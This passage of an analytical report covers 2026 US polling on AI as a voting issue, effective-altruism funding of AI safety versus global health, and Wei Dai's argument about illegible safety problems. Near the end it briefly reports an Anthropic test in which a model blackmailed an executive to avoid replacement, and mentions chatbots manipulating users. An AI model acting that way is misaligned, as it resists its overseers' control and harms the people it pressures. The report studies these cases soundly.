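Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, so pollsters had to ask how much AI mattered to voters, not only whether it worried them. Three surveys differ in how many issues respondents could choose. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters could call any number of 16 issues very important to their vote. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* and Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* both report an AP-NORC poll that asked 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October what the next Congress should treat as its highest priorities. In April, before the alarm, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters.

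| Survey | Economy or living costs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: very important to respondents' votes | 84% | 44% |
| AP-NORC: among the highest priorities for Congress | 80% | about 40% (new AI laws) |
| Punchbowl News: one of voters' top three issues, according to staff | 93% (inflation) | 6% (AI or data centres) |

Pew's 44% is a modest figure, since the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important and AI came 11th, below education and abortion. The staff survey is not directly comparable, because it records what political professionals guessed about voters some months earlier. But it suggests that few people pick an issue of middling importance when they can choose only three.

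In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two weeks later, only about four in ten voters in another AP-NORC poll wanted new AI laws to be among Congress's highest priorities. The two views are compatible, because the September question involved no trade-off.

The AP Voter Poll asked about 80,000 people who voted in November to name the single most important issue facing the country. About four in ten named the economy and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) and Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for AI and every other subject combined. Pew also let people answer in their own words. Government ethics came second with just 9%, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026), so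 AI cannot have exceeded that share.

Gallup's survey of 1,057 registered voters from 1 to 19 October found a similar order at the top. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading issues. *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* (UA.News) reports that 50%, 50% and 47% of voters, respectively, called them extremely important. Climate change came last of 11 issues, at 29%, despite decades of warnings from scientists.

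AI ranked higher in a September poll by Emerson, which placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and petrol prices among the factors in people's votes, according to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*. Emerson asked about regulation, whereas Pew asked about AI in general, and the two offered voters different lists of issues. Emerson also asked when the warnings were fresh. Even so, voters ranked the Iran war first, and the war had also driven up petrol prices.

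Partisans differed more about how important AI was to their votes than about whether it was dangerous. Equal shares of left and right in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote. Part of that gap is not specific to AI, because Democrats called about nine issues very important on average and Republicans about seven. Saad also notes that Democrats rated most of Gallup's issues as more important than Republicans did.

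Voters may support a policy without letting it decide their vote. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI. Quinnipiac's Tim Malloy described the choice as between a candidate who wants to slow AI down a bit and one who is "more go, go, go". But someone could prefer the cautious candidate's position on AI and still vote for the other because of the price of petrol.

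Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on an issue before it can change their choice. In AP-NORC's September poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, so more than half the public had no partisan reason to vote on the issue, however worried they were.

### Data centres and power bills

Data centres, the warehouses full of computers that run AI, were a major factor for over half of the voters in the CBS News exit poll, though not the most important issue. Big majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres a central part of their campaigns, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

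In the Quinnipiac poll, majorities of Democrats (85%), independents (76%) and Republicans (55%) said they would oppose an AI data centre where they lived. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked them. Among Republicans the figures were 44% and 14%, so a candidate from either party had more to gain than lose by objecting to local data centres.

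Public anger over electricity bills and data centres began well before the alarm, and it did not depend on believing that AI might kill people. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) reported that electricity costs had been a key issue in that November's elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia. In Georgia, Democrats ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month for a typical household, and proposed to spend $15 billion on new generating capacity, mainly for data centres. Peter Hubbard, one of the winning Democrats, accused the commission of rubber-stamping the increases.

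Analysts attributed rising electricity bills partly to data centres, and also to grid repairs and protection against extreme weather. Voters who named the cost of living as the top issue may therefore have been thinking partly of AI, though only of its effect on their bills. Polls that rank the two issues separately may slightly understate how much AI mattered to voters.

Malloy attributed the opposition in his poll to worries about the environment, noise and energy. Fear of extinction could also have contributed. Most voters in the CBS exit poll thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters tended to oppose a data centre in their community. A general fear of AI may have added to this local opposition. But "more harm than good" covers lost jobs, fraud and poor schoolwork as well as extinction, and the exit poll does not separate them.

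Expectations about jobs seem similarly connected to the wider mood. CBS News found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, found that half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. That is slightly more than the 48% very concerned about people being unable to find work, but well below the 74% very concerned about petrol and energy prices.

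The polls suggest that AI became an election issue mainly because of concerns about power bills, neighbourhoods and jobs. The alarm over extinction probably drew more attention to AI as a whole, but there is little evidence that it changed votes. The 44% who chose AI as a voting issue in Pew's survey could have had any of these dangers in mind.

### Threats that people name unprompted

Every American poll about extinction described above suggested the idea to respondents before measuring it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, avoided this in Britain. From 31 July to 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any.

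| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons (2024 figure includes other weapons of mass destruction) | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

The second column comes from a YouGov poll in which people could select up to three causes from a list. The share of people choosing AI was nearly twice as high when it was on the list, while the shares for climate change, pandemics and asteroids were lower. The effect of the list is larger than it looks, because YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the 2024 survey named three. AI made up about 3% of all answers in the 2024 survey, where people thought of the causes themselves, and between 8% and 9% in the YouGov poll.

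Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may have already thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, in which case seeing AI on a pollster's list would reassure them that the answer is respectable. Campaigners would need to tell the first group about the danger and the second that other people believe in it.

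More people might name AI in America today, after the summer of 2026, than did in Britain in 2024. Similar surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory had found that 7% of people named it in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. All of these figures are low compared with the 15% median probability that Americans gave when Rethink Priorities asked them directly about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was only about 1%, so a large group thought the danger remote despite the higher median.

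The list also had little effect on the order of the risks. Climate change and nuclear weapons came top by either method, and AI never came close to them. Yet American voters put climate change last on Gallup's list in 2026. The two results come from different countries, but they are a reason not to assume that people will vote on the risk they think is most likely to wipe them out.

### Messages about jobs and children

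If people rarely volunteer extinction as a concern and seldom vote on it, campaigners might do better to talk about other risks from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues had reached that conclusion eight months before the Hugging Face attack. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

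They offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, and tend to defend their existing views when they get one. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. And they respond best to information that relates to their own lives, but nobody has experienced a machine taking over.

Trippenbach and colleagues find a similar pattern in internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine, a danger any parent can imagine. The researchers argue that campaigns on such everyday concerns would make AI more important to voters and create "policy demand" for measures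 that also reduce the larger danger.

The paper's authors take the risk of extinction seriously and want the public to demand action. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries supports much of the argument. Their aim does not obviously bias the result against extinction, since they would presumably have liked people to respond to that danger. But it does determine how they judged success. They say a message "performs" if it makes people want to act, whether or not it leaves them with an accurate view of the risks.

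Events since then have partly supported them. Data centres mobilised voters in 2026 in a way that the risk of extinction did not, and the share of people who saw a risk to humankind hardly changed. But the death-avoidance theory does not easily explain why most people readily tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity. They agree that it could and then base their votes on petrol prices, so the risk seems more likely to be losing out to other concerns than to be pushed out of mind because it causes anxiety.

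The tests also predate the incidents. Trippenbach and colleagues say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. By that reasoning, warnings about losing control of AI should work better once people have seen agents break into real companies, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out.

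### The case for saying it plainly

The argument for talking openly about extinction is that other complaints about AI lead the public to ask for things that would not prevent it. People who are angry about data centres want fewer of them near their homes. A company can meet that demand by building elsewhere, and a state can meet it with rules on noise, water and electricity prices. Workers who fear for their jobs may want retraining or compensation. None of these measures would help keep a powerful AI system under human control. Trippenbach and colleagues are relying on these campaigns to produce support for broader safeguards, but politicians tend to deliver what voters complained about. A senator who proposes to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, as Sanders did in September, needs voters who have heard the reasons for a ban.

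There are exceptions where the same law serves both purposes, and in those cases the strategy works. For example, a shortage of data centres could slow the training of the most capable models, and independent testing might protect children as well as humanity.

Candour also matters to outsiders who, like Goldman's layperson, cannot check the claims and rely on experts to report what they believe. If specialists who mainly fear extinction talk about jobs because that message tests better, their public statements stop being good evidence of what they think is most dangerous. The strategy is also easy to discover, since its proponents have published it. A voter who learns of it has some reason to discount what the same people say about jobs, even if it is all true.

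Plain statements may be especially useful to people who already worry and feel foolish about it. The 2023 statement was partly intended to help such people, and Rethink Priorities' second explanation implies that they exist among the public too. The AP-NORC poll also suggests that people other than specialists can discuss losing control of AI, since about eight in ten adults across the two parties' combined 2026 electorates consider human control of AI as important as protecting workers.

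The 89 people surveyed at Harvard in March 2026, whose estimates of the risk rose sharply after a talk, had heard the argument itself rather than a headline. But Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people already active on AI safety have an unusual ability to hear about mortal danger and act on it, and people who choose to attend such a talk may share it. The survey also measured only the attendees' beliefs, so it doesn't show whether any of them later wrote to a senator or changed their vote.

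## Open Philanthropy and GiveWell: giving with and without measurable results

People who work to prevent extinction do not need voters to share their priorities, because much of their money comes from a few wealthy donors. Many of these donors follow effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Two of its main organisations require different kinds of trust from donors. GiveWell recommends health programmes in poor countries and publishes its evidence for them. Open Philanthropy began as a project within GiveWell and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It pays for bed nets, but also funds work on AI and engineered pathogens that may never have a measurable result.

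### GiveWell's standard

GiveWell looks for programmes that researchers have studied rigorously, preferably more than once. According to GiveWell's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it also considers how much good each dollar does, what an organisation would do with more money, and whether it would accept public scrutiny. GiveWell publishes its calculations and its doubts so that readers can reach their own conclusions. It estimates that its grants to top charities between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for about $4,500 on average.

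That is far more than many charities claim. GiveWell (2017) quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on a charity whose literature said that a $10 bed net could save a life, but most children who get a net would have survived without one. The economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that 100 nets save one child a year and last five years, or $200 per life. Even the $200 figure assumes that families use every net. A donor with no medical training can follow each of these corrections.

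Experts' estimates need checking too. In 2011 GiveWell investigated a published estimate from a standard reference work on disease control and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell could find the errors because the estimate came from a calculation that others could rework, which isn't true of Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 existential risk from AI.

The $4,500 figure is still partly guesswork. GiveWell has to decide how much preventing a death is worth compared with raising a poor family's income, and how well a trial's results will hold in another country. It does not take its own figures literally, but a reader who disagrees with one of these judgments can find it and replace it. GiveWell also accepts that its strict criteria probably exclude some giving opportunities that are better than the ones it recommends.

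### The reasoning behind hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was then running Open Philanthropy, made the case for funding such opportunities. He called the approach hits-based giving, in which a funder supports many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will be major successes. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of his essay, treats two $1 million grants as equally promising if one will certainly prevent 500 deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

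Philanthropy has had some successes so large that one of them could make up for a great many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which by one common estimate saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded research on the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment avoided it.

These are well-known successes, and nobody has compiled a comparable list of failures. Karnofsky acknowledged this possible bias, but replied that a list of the leading philanthropists on each of these subjects, made beforehand, would have been short. A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 towards a study of how often the approach works.

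Karnofsky argues for giving without strong evidence because good evidence takes years and a lot of money to collect. If an idea already has it, along with the support of most experts, other funders have probably found the idea too, so a funder who insists on proof will tend to fund ideas late. This is plausible for new research, but less so for cheap health care, where GiveWell still finds well-tested programmes that need money. Open Philanthropy acknowledges this in the title of its article *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

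### The grant officer's judgment

Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to decide on each grant because he thought large groups with different opinions tend to settle on something defensible and rarely on anything extraordinary. In 2016, he and Cari Tuna, who provided most of the money together with Dustin Moskovitz, still approved every grant. In the long term, they aimed to let the person who knew most about a cause choose its strategy and grants. Managers would press that person on the most doubtful points but never demand a complete explanation, and they would ask less as their trust grew.

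Open Philanthropy was trying to avoid a problem it had seen at other foundations, where officers have to persuade superiors who know less about the subject. Those officers often recommend grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think best, which wastes the expertise the foundation hired them for.

Open Philanthropy expected to do many things that are "hard to justify in a convincing way to outsiders". It promised to publish the main arguments for and against each decision, but warned that readers would often be unsure whether the decision was right. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy's reports, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give people who did not already trust it enough reason to do so. This puts outsiders in the position of Goldman's layperson, because they have to evaluate the officer instead of the grant.

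Results can eventually show that a program officer was a good hire. When Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to run its work on farm animals, it wrote publicly that he might be too inexperienced, since he was only a couple of years out of law school. Campaigns it funded have since won promises from over 2,700 companies to stop using cages, and anyone can look up these promises and ask whether the companies have kept them.

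### A 2% chance that nobody can check

Suppose a donor has $4.5 million. A health programme that saves one life per $4,500 could use it to save 1,000 people, and for simplicity the donor treats this as certain. A grant officer instead proposes a research project with a 2% chance of saving 100,000 people. The project's expected value is 2,000 lives, so a donor who accepts the 2% estimate and cares only about expected value should fund it, even though it has a 98% chance of failing.

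Now suppose the donor cannot check the 2%. The officer may be right, but the real chance may be only 0.1%.

| Donor's credence that the officer is right | Average chance of success | Expected lives saved by the research |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 1.05% | 1,050 |
| 25% | 0.58% | 575 |

If the donor thinks the officer is 50% likely to be right, the research is still slightly better than the certain 1,000 lives. At 25%, it is much worse. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how much the donor trusts the officer, and experience is a poor guide to that. If a donor who starts at 50% funds six such projects and all of them fail, their credence should drop to about 47%, just low enough to favour the health programme. But six failures in a row are 89% likely even if the officer is right, so a donor who responds correctly to the evidence will usually abandon the research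 even when it really is twice as good.

The donor also has a reason to start below 50%. Officers recommend the most promising of many proposals, so their estimates for those proposals are likely to be too high, an effect called the optimizer's curse. In the essay's current version, Coefficient Giving similarly suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says that uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to favour safer grants. It also says that it tries to fund only people with clear goals and "legible outputs".

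Projects to prevent extinction are harder still to judge, because a success may leave no evidence. The polio vaccine visibly ended epidemics, but a decade without an engineered pandemic would look the same whether a grant had prevented one or nobody had tried to cause one. Coefficient Giving's essay describes three successes from its own grantmaking, in protein design, housing policy and farm animal welfare. It lists a campaign for pandemic preparedness after Covid-19 among the disappointments, because governments never authorised most of the proposed spending.

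Coefficient Giving can point to growth in the AI work it funds. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The first full programme had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety or security. These are measurable results, and good evidence that the officer who made the grant could spot a promising organisation, but they do not show how much, if at all, the alumni have reduced the chance of catastrophe.

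### Money, labour and talk in the movement

Critics of effective altruism often say that the movement used to buy bed nets and now talks about AI. Whether that is true depends on which kind of attention is measured. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd gave what he called extremely rough estimates of how the movement divided its money and labour in 2019. The labour estimates come from a survey of the movement's most engaged members.

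| Cause | Share of funding, 2019 | Share of labour, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 44% | 6% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% |
| AI | 10% | 18% |
| Biosecurity | 10% | 4% |

AI was the largest category of work, yet global health received more than four times as much money. One reason, as a commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimates pointed out, is that global health has a huge workforce outside the effective altruism movement. Donors can hire nurses and logistics staff who have never heard of effective altruism, whereas hardly anyone outside the movement was working on AI risk.

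Adding money and labour together requires a price for labour. Todd valued a year of work at $100,000, which put global health at 30% of all resources and AI at 13%. Another commenter thought $400,000 was more accurate. With Todd's headcounts, that figure would narrow the gap to about 18% for global health and 16% for AI.

The movement's leaders wanted AI to receive a larger share of resources than it was getting. At a 2020 meeting attended mainly by staff of organisations focused on the long-term future, participants on average would have given AI 28% of resources and global poverty 9%. The leaders' views gave a very different impression of the movement than its spending did.

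How much people talk about a cause is harder to count, and they sometimes get it wrong. In 2022 a widely shared tweet claimed that a conference in Boston had neglected global poverty. Ben Kuhn searched the conference app and found five talks on global health, six on animal welfare, and four talks and a panel on AI. He posted the numbers in a comment on *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence* (Young, 2022), and the person who wrote the tweet then posted a correction.

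One conference agenda is limited evidence of what the rest of the movement talks about. In the same discussion, a donor who had first valued the movement for its evidence-based giving said that everyone he spoke to at an online conference in 2020 was focused on subjects such as AI safety and wild animals. Both accounts can be accurate. Organisers can balance a programme, but they do not choose what people discuss between sessions, and newcomers may judge a movement mostly by those conversations.

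### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Global health still received the most money in 2025. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) gives rough shares for more than 70 organisations, based partly on non-public data. Todd and Moore counted different organisations, so small differences between the years do not show a real change.

| Source of money | Global health | All catastrophic risks, including AI |
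|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, 2019 | 44% | 22% |
| Whole movement, 2025 | about 50% | about 30% |
| Coefficient Giving alone, 2025 | about 35% | about 50% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about 70% | about 10% |

The critics are much closer to the truth about Coefficient Giving than about everyone else. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, about a third of the roughly $1 billion it directed in total. The movement's largest funder thus gave similar amounts to AI and global health. Of its 119 staff who work on grants, 43 are on AI teams.

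Berger had doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that people who expected powerful AI soon have made much more accurate predictions than he has. This is the kind of track record Goldman recommends, but it covers the speed of AI progress, not the danger.

Outsiders have trouble checking even how much Coefficient Giving spends. Manifund notes that the grantmaker's public database is missing a $160 million AI grant that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026. One commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought the database might omit as much as half of the grantmaker's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. GiveWell, by contrast, publishes a list of all its grants.

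Both kinds of giving have grown a lot in 2026. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Most of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which in July raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It has allocated another $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds. Its largest grant was for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with $212 million from Coefficient Giving and $64 million from GiveWell.

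Funding for AI safety may nevertheless catch up with funding for global health this year. Manifund's estimates for the other AI safety funders add up to about $850 million. That total counts some money twice, because funders give through one another. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which is not part of the movement and by November had not published a list of the grants it was finalising in June.

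Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge. One reason for it is that measurable programmes can use more money quickly, since delivering more vaccines is easier than finding more good researchers. The article also mentions that GiveWell's work has stronger feedback loops than many other areas. Another reason for the increase is that poor countries will need less aid later if AI makes the world far richer, so the grantmaker would rather spend its health budget now.

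### Prizes, delegation and outside review

Funders who cannot measure results have looked for other ways to find out whether they are wrong, such as offering prizes for arguments that change their minds. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published an estimate that there was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AI if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this figure below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for a bigger change. FTX went bankrupt two months later, before the fund had awarded the main prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays, several of which argued that common fears about AI were exaggerated.

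Such prizes show outsiders what a funder believes and reward critics, who otherwise have little to gain from writing a long rebuttal. But a persuasive essay may be wrong, and the funder usually decides whether it has been persuaded. If Garfinkel is right that nobody can analyse AI risk well enough to move a reasonable person far from 10%, a prize for a large change in the funder's estimate might also go unclaimed for years, even if 10% is wrong.

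Other donors let other people choose their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relied on twelve part-time evaluators in 2026. About 40 other people each control a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants. Delegation limits the damage from one person's bad judgment, but the outcome can surprise the organisers. In 2026 they expected to spend $2 million to $4 million on Freedom, one of the fund's three tracks, and it received $31 million.

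Several evaluators may not give independent opinions, though. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* calculates that 86% of the fund's money went to AI in 2025 and 7% to biosecurity. Evaluators chosen by a donor who is worried about AI can disagree about which AI projects are best but still share the assumption that an outsider most wants to test.

Outside review is less common. After evaluators and applicants complained about the 2026 round, the fund's organisers asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The reviewers could not veto grants, and five of the nine are anonymous. Individual donors have few sources of independent advice. Moore could name only one charity evaluator, Founders Pledge, that covers pandemics or AI risk, although several grantmakers work on both.

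Coefficient Giving's officers also forecast each grant's chance of success and track the results. After a few hundred grants, it should be clear whether projects an officer gave a 20% chance succeed about one time in five. If the grantmaker published these records for each officer, they would come closest to giving Karnofsky's trusted individual a record that others could check. Even then, the record would cover goals such as finishing a study or hiring a team.

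### The fall in funding for nuclear risk

The case of nuclear war suggests that risks do not attract money more easily when outsiders can judge them. People know roughly how many warheads exist, historians have studied the close calls, and the destruction of Hiroshima is widely known. Yet work on reducing the danger lost its main philanthropic funder, the MacArthur Foundation, at a time when Ord thought the danger was rising.

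MacArthur announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, after an outside evaluation found no clear path from its grants to its ambitious long-term goal for reducing nuclear danger. A donor can understand a risk well and still not know whether a grant is reducing it. Treaties depend on a few governments, and a philanthropist may fund arms control for ten years while relations between those governments worsen for unrelated reasons.

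Like GiveWell, MacArthur wanted to see a connection between its money and the results. A hits-based funder might have stayed, reasoning that a small chance of preventing a nuclear war would justify many fruitless grants. MacArthur's departure may even have allowed other funders to achieve more with each additional grant for reducing nuclear risk, because good projects were suddenly short of money. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but that fund alone does not replace MacArthur's grants, which had provided nearly half of the field's income.

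By contrast, donors have multiplied their spending on AI risk, even though outsiders find the danger much harder to evaluate and nobody can yet show that a grant has reduced it. Visible progress in AI presumably explains part of the increase, as do the attitudes of a few very rich people, some of whom made their fortunes in technology.

### A few donors and the choice of risks

This dependence on a few people is one of the main complaints in *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a view of the future that most of the world does not share, in which humanity uses advanced technology to reach an enormous potential. A small and unrepresentative group that holds this view has greatly influenced which dangers count as existential and which remedies are acceptable. Cremer and Kemp want more varied methods and more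 democratic decisions about how much risk to accept, since everyone would suffer the consequences.

They argue that money makes the problem worse. Cremer wrote when the paper came out that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding. If researchers believe this, they will publish less criticism than they could, whether or not any funder would retaliate. Outsiders should then give less weight to broad agreement in the literature because, as Goldman argues, some of the people who agree might not have been free to disagree. The neglect of obscure problems within AI safety, which the researcher Wei Dai has written about, could have a similar cause.

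Karnofsky gave much of the funders' reply in 2016, when he argued that committees and consensus filter out unusual ideas. He preferred a world in which individuals pursue what excites them and the better ideas gain support as they prove their value. Coefficient Giving still holds that view. By this argument, a democratic process would probably have rejected AI safety in 2015, when hardly anyone took it seriously, and the field would have had far fewer trained researchers when ChatGPT appeared.

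Funders have also tried to reduce conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it would by default donate its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity, so that it would not profit from the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, another AI safety funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

The reply is persuasive about committees but weaker about the concentration of funding. Karnofsky's preferred world needs many individuals with money of their own, so that another funder can support an idea that one rejects. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the amount it raised from other donors, to over $200 million, but that was only about a fifth of what it gave. Most of the rest came from Tuna and Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund might have been the obvious alternative for a researcher they turned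 down, but in 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as its second funder and is providing $29 million of the $63 million in its main round.

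## Wei Dai's argument about which AI safety problems are neglected

A donor who funds AI safety still has to choose which problems to fund. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that choosing the obvious problems can do harm. The outsiders in his argument are the company leaders who decide whether to release an AI system and the policymakers who decide whether to allow it. A problem can be illegible to them because it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked.

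The argument has four steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a safety problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They may well release it despite an unsolved problem that they do not understand or have never noticed.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.
4. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait, so it is almost as good as solving the problem.

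Dai concludes that for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has little value and may even do harm.

### An example with dates

Suppose a company could release a powerful AI system in 2030, but the system has two flaws. The company's leaders understand that it helps people make weapons, and researchers will fix this in 2034. The leaders have not noticed that it also gives subtly bad advice on moral questions, which researchers will fix in 2036. An extra team could fix either flaw three years sooner, or it could get the leaders to understand the second flaw by 2032.

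| What the extra team does | Legible problem solved | Illegible problem solved | System released | Years in use with the illegible problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2034 | 2036 | 2034 | 2 |
| Solves the legible problem | 2031 | 2036 | 2031 | 5 |
| Solves the illegible problem | 2034 | 2033 | 2034 | 0 |
| Explains the illegible problem | 2034 | 2036 | 2036 | 0 |

Solving the legible problem early means people use a flawed system for five years instead of two. Explaining the illegible problem keeps people from using the flawed system, just as solving it would, but the company has to wait two years longer.

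Once the leaders understand the second problem, solving it also brings the release forward. Dai therefore advises researchers to consider switching problems when theirs becomes legible, if others remain that leaders have not noticed. For a similar reason, he thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, relies too much on the danger that a misaligned AI will take over. If someone made a breakthrough on that problem, the public would see no further reason to wait.

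### What Dai considers obscure

Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists or says it wants to cause human extinction. He gave no examples of illegible problems in the original post because he expected readers to dismiss unfamiliar ones. After many people asked, he published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025).

One problem on Dai's list is whether AI will be good at philosophy. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe, and part of that work is philosophical, such as deciding what an AI should value. Nobody can test a theory of ethics by running it, as they can a program. In a 2026 interview, Dai and the research organisation Forethought discussed whether the wisdom of AI systems will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. A minister who sees a model's excellent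 mathematics scores might not think to ask whether its wisdom has kept up. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable but is more hopeful that AI can do good philosophy.

Another problem is that human morality may be a poor guide for a powerful AI. Dai thinks that moral views often come from competition for status, which can amplify some arbitrary value with frightening results. For example, members of a movement might compete to seem the most devoted until they all endorse something cruel. An AI that faithfully served them would then help them do it. Dai suggests that people ignore this problem because they would be embarrassed to admit to holding a moral view for the sake of status.

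Dai also lists the concentration of power that could result if AI systems cooperate very well. Large organisations today waste effort because their members have different aims and keep information from each other. Copies of one AI might have neither problem, so a company or state that ran on them could grow well past the size at which a human organisation becomes unmanageable.

Dai writes that some of the problems he lists have become more widely understood, though the list does not mark which ones. The most likely candidate is AI manipulating people, whether or not anyone intends it. There have been reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots and of users who became delusional, and people can understand these without knowing any philosophy.

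Researchers can also make a problem legible on purpose. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model working for a fictional company tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point of the experiment was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The story lets legislators picture an AI system working against its owners, but it does not show how likely this is outside a staged test.

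Not all illegible problems are philosophical. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that safety testers still assume failures will appear in a model's output and be "immediately legible". But a system can seem competent while its users gradually stop checking its work, and no single answer would alert its developer to this.

### Why researchers neglect them too

Dai expects problems that are illegible to leaders to also be illegible to many researchers and funders. Researchers may also need results that other people can appreciate. In the forum exchange *Why do you think this work has less value than solving philosophical problems in AI safety?*, a researcher at Oxford University told Dai that his job required "some legible research that an appreciable number of other people are finding useful". He added that he works far better when he has a definite way to approach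 a problem. Funders who want evidence of progress would probably push researchers further toward legible work and problems they know how to approach.

Dai says he noticed the argument while wondering why he felt bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. He realised that he wanted them to work on illegible problems. One reader replied that Carlsmith could make such problems legible to his new colleagues, and Dai hoped he would.

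### Companies that deploy anyway

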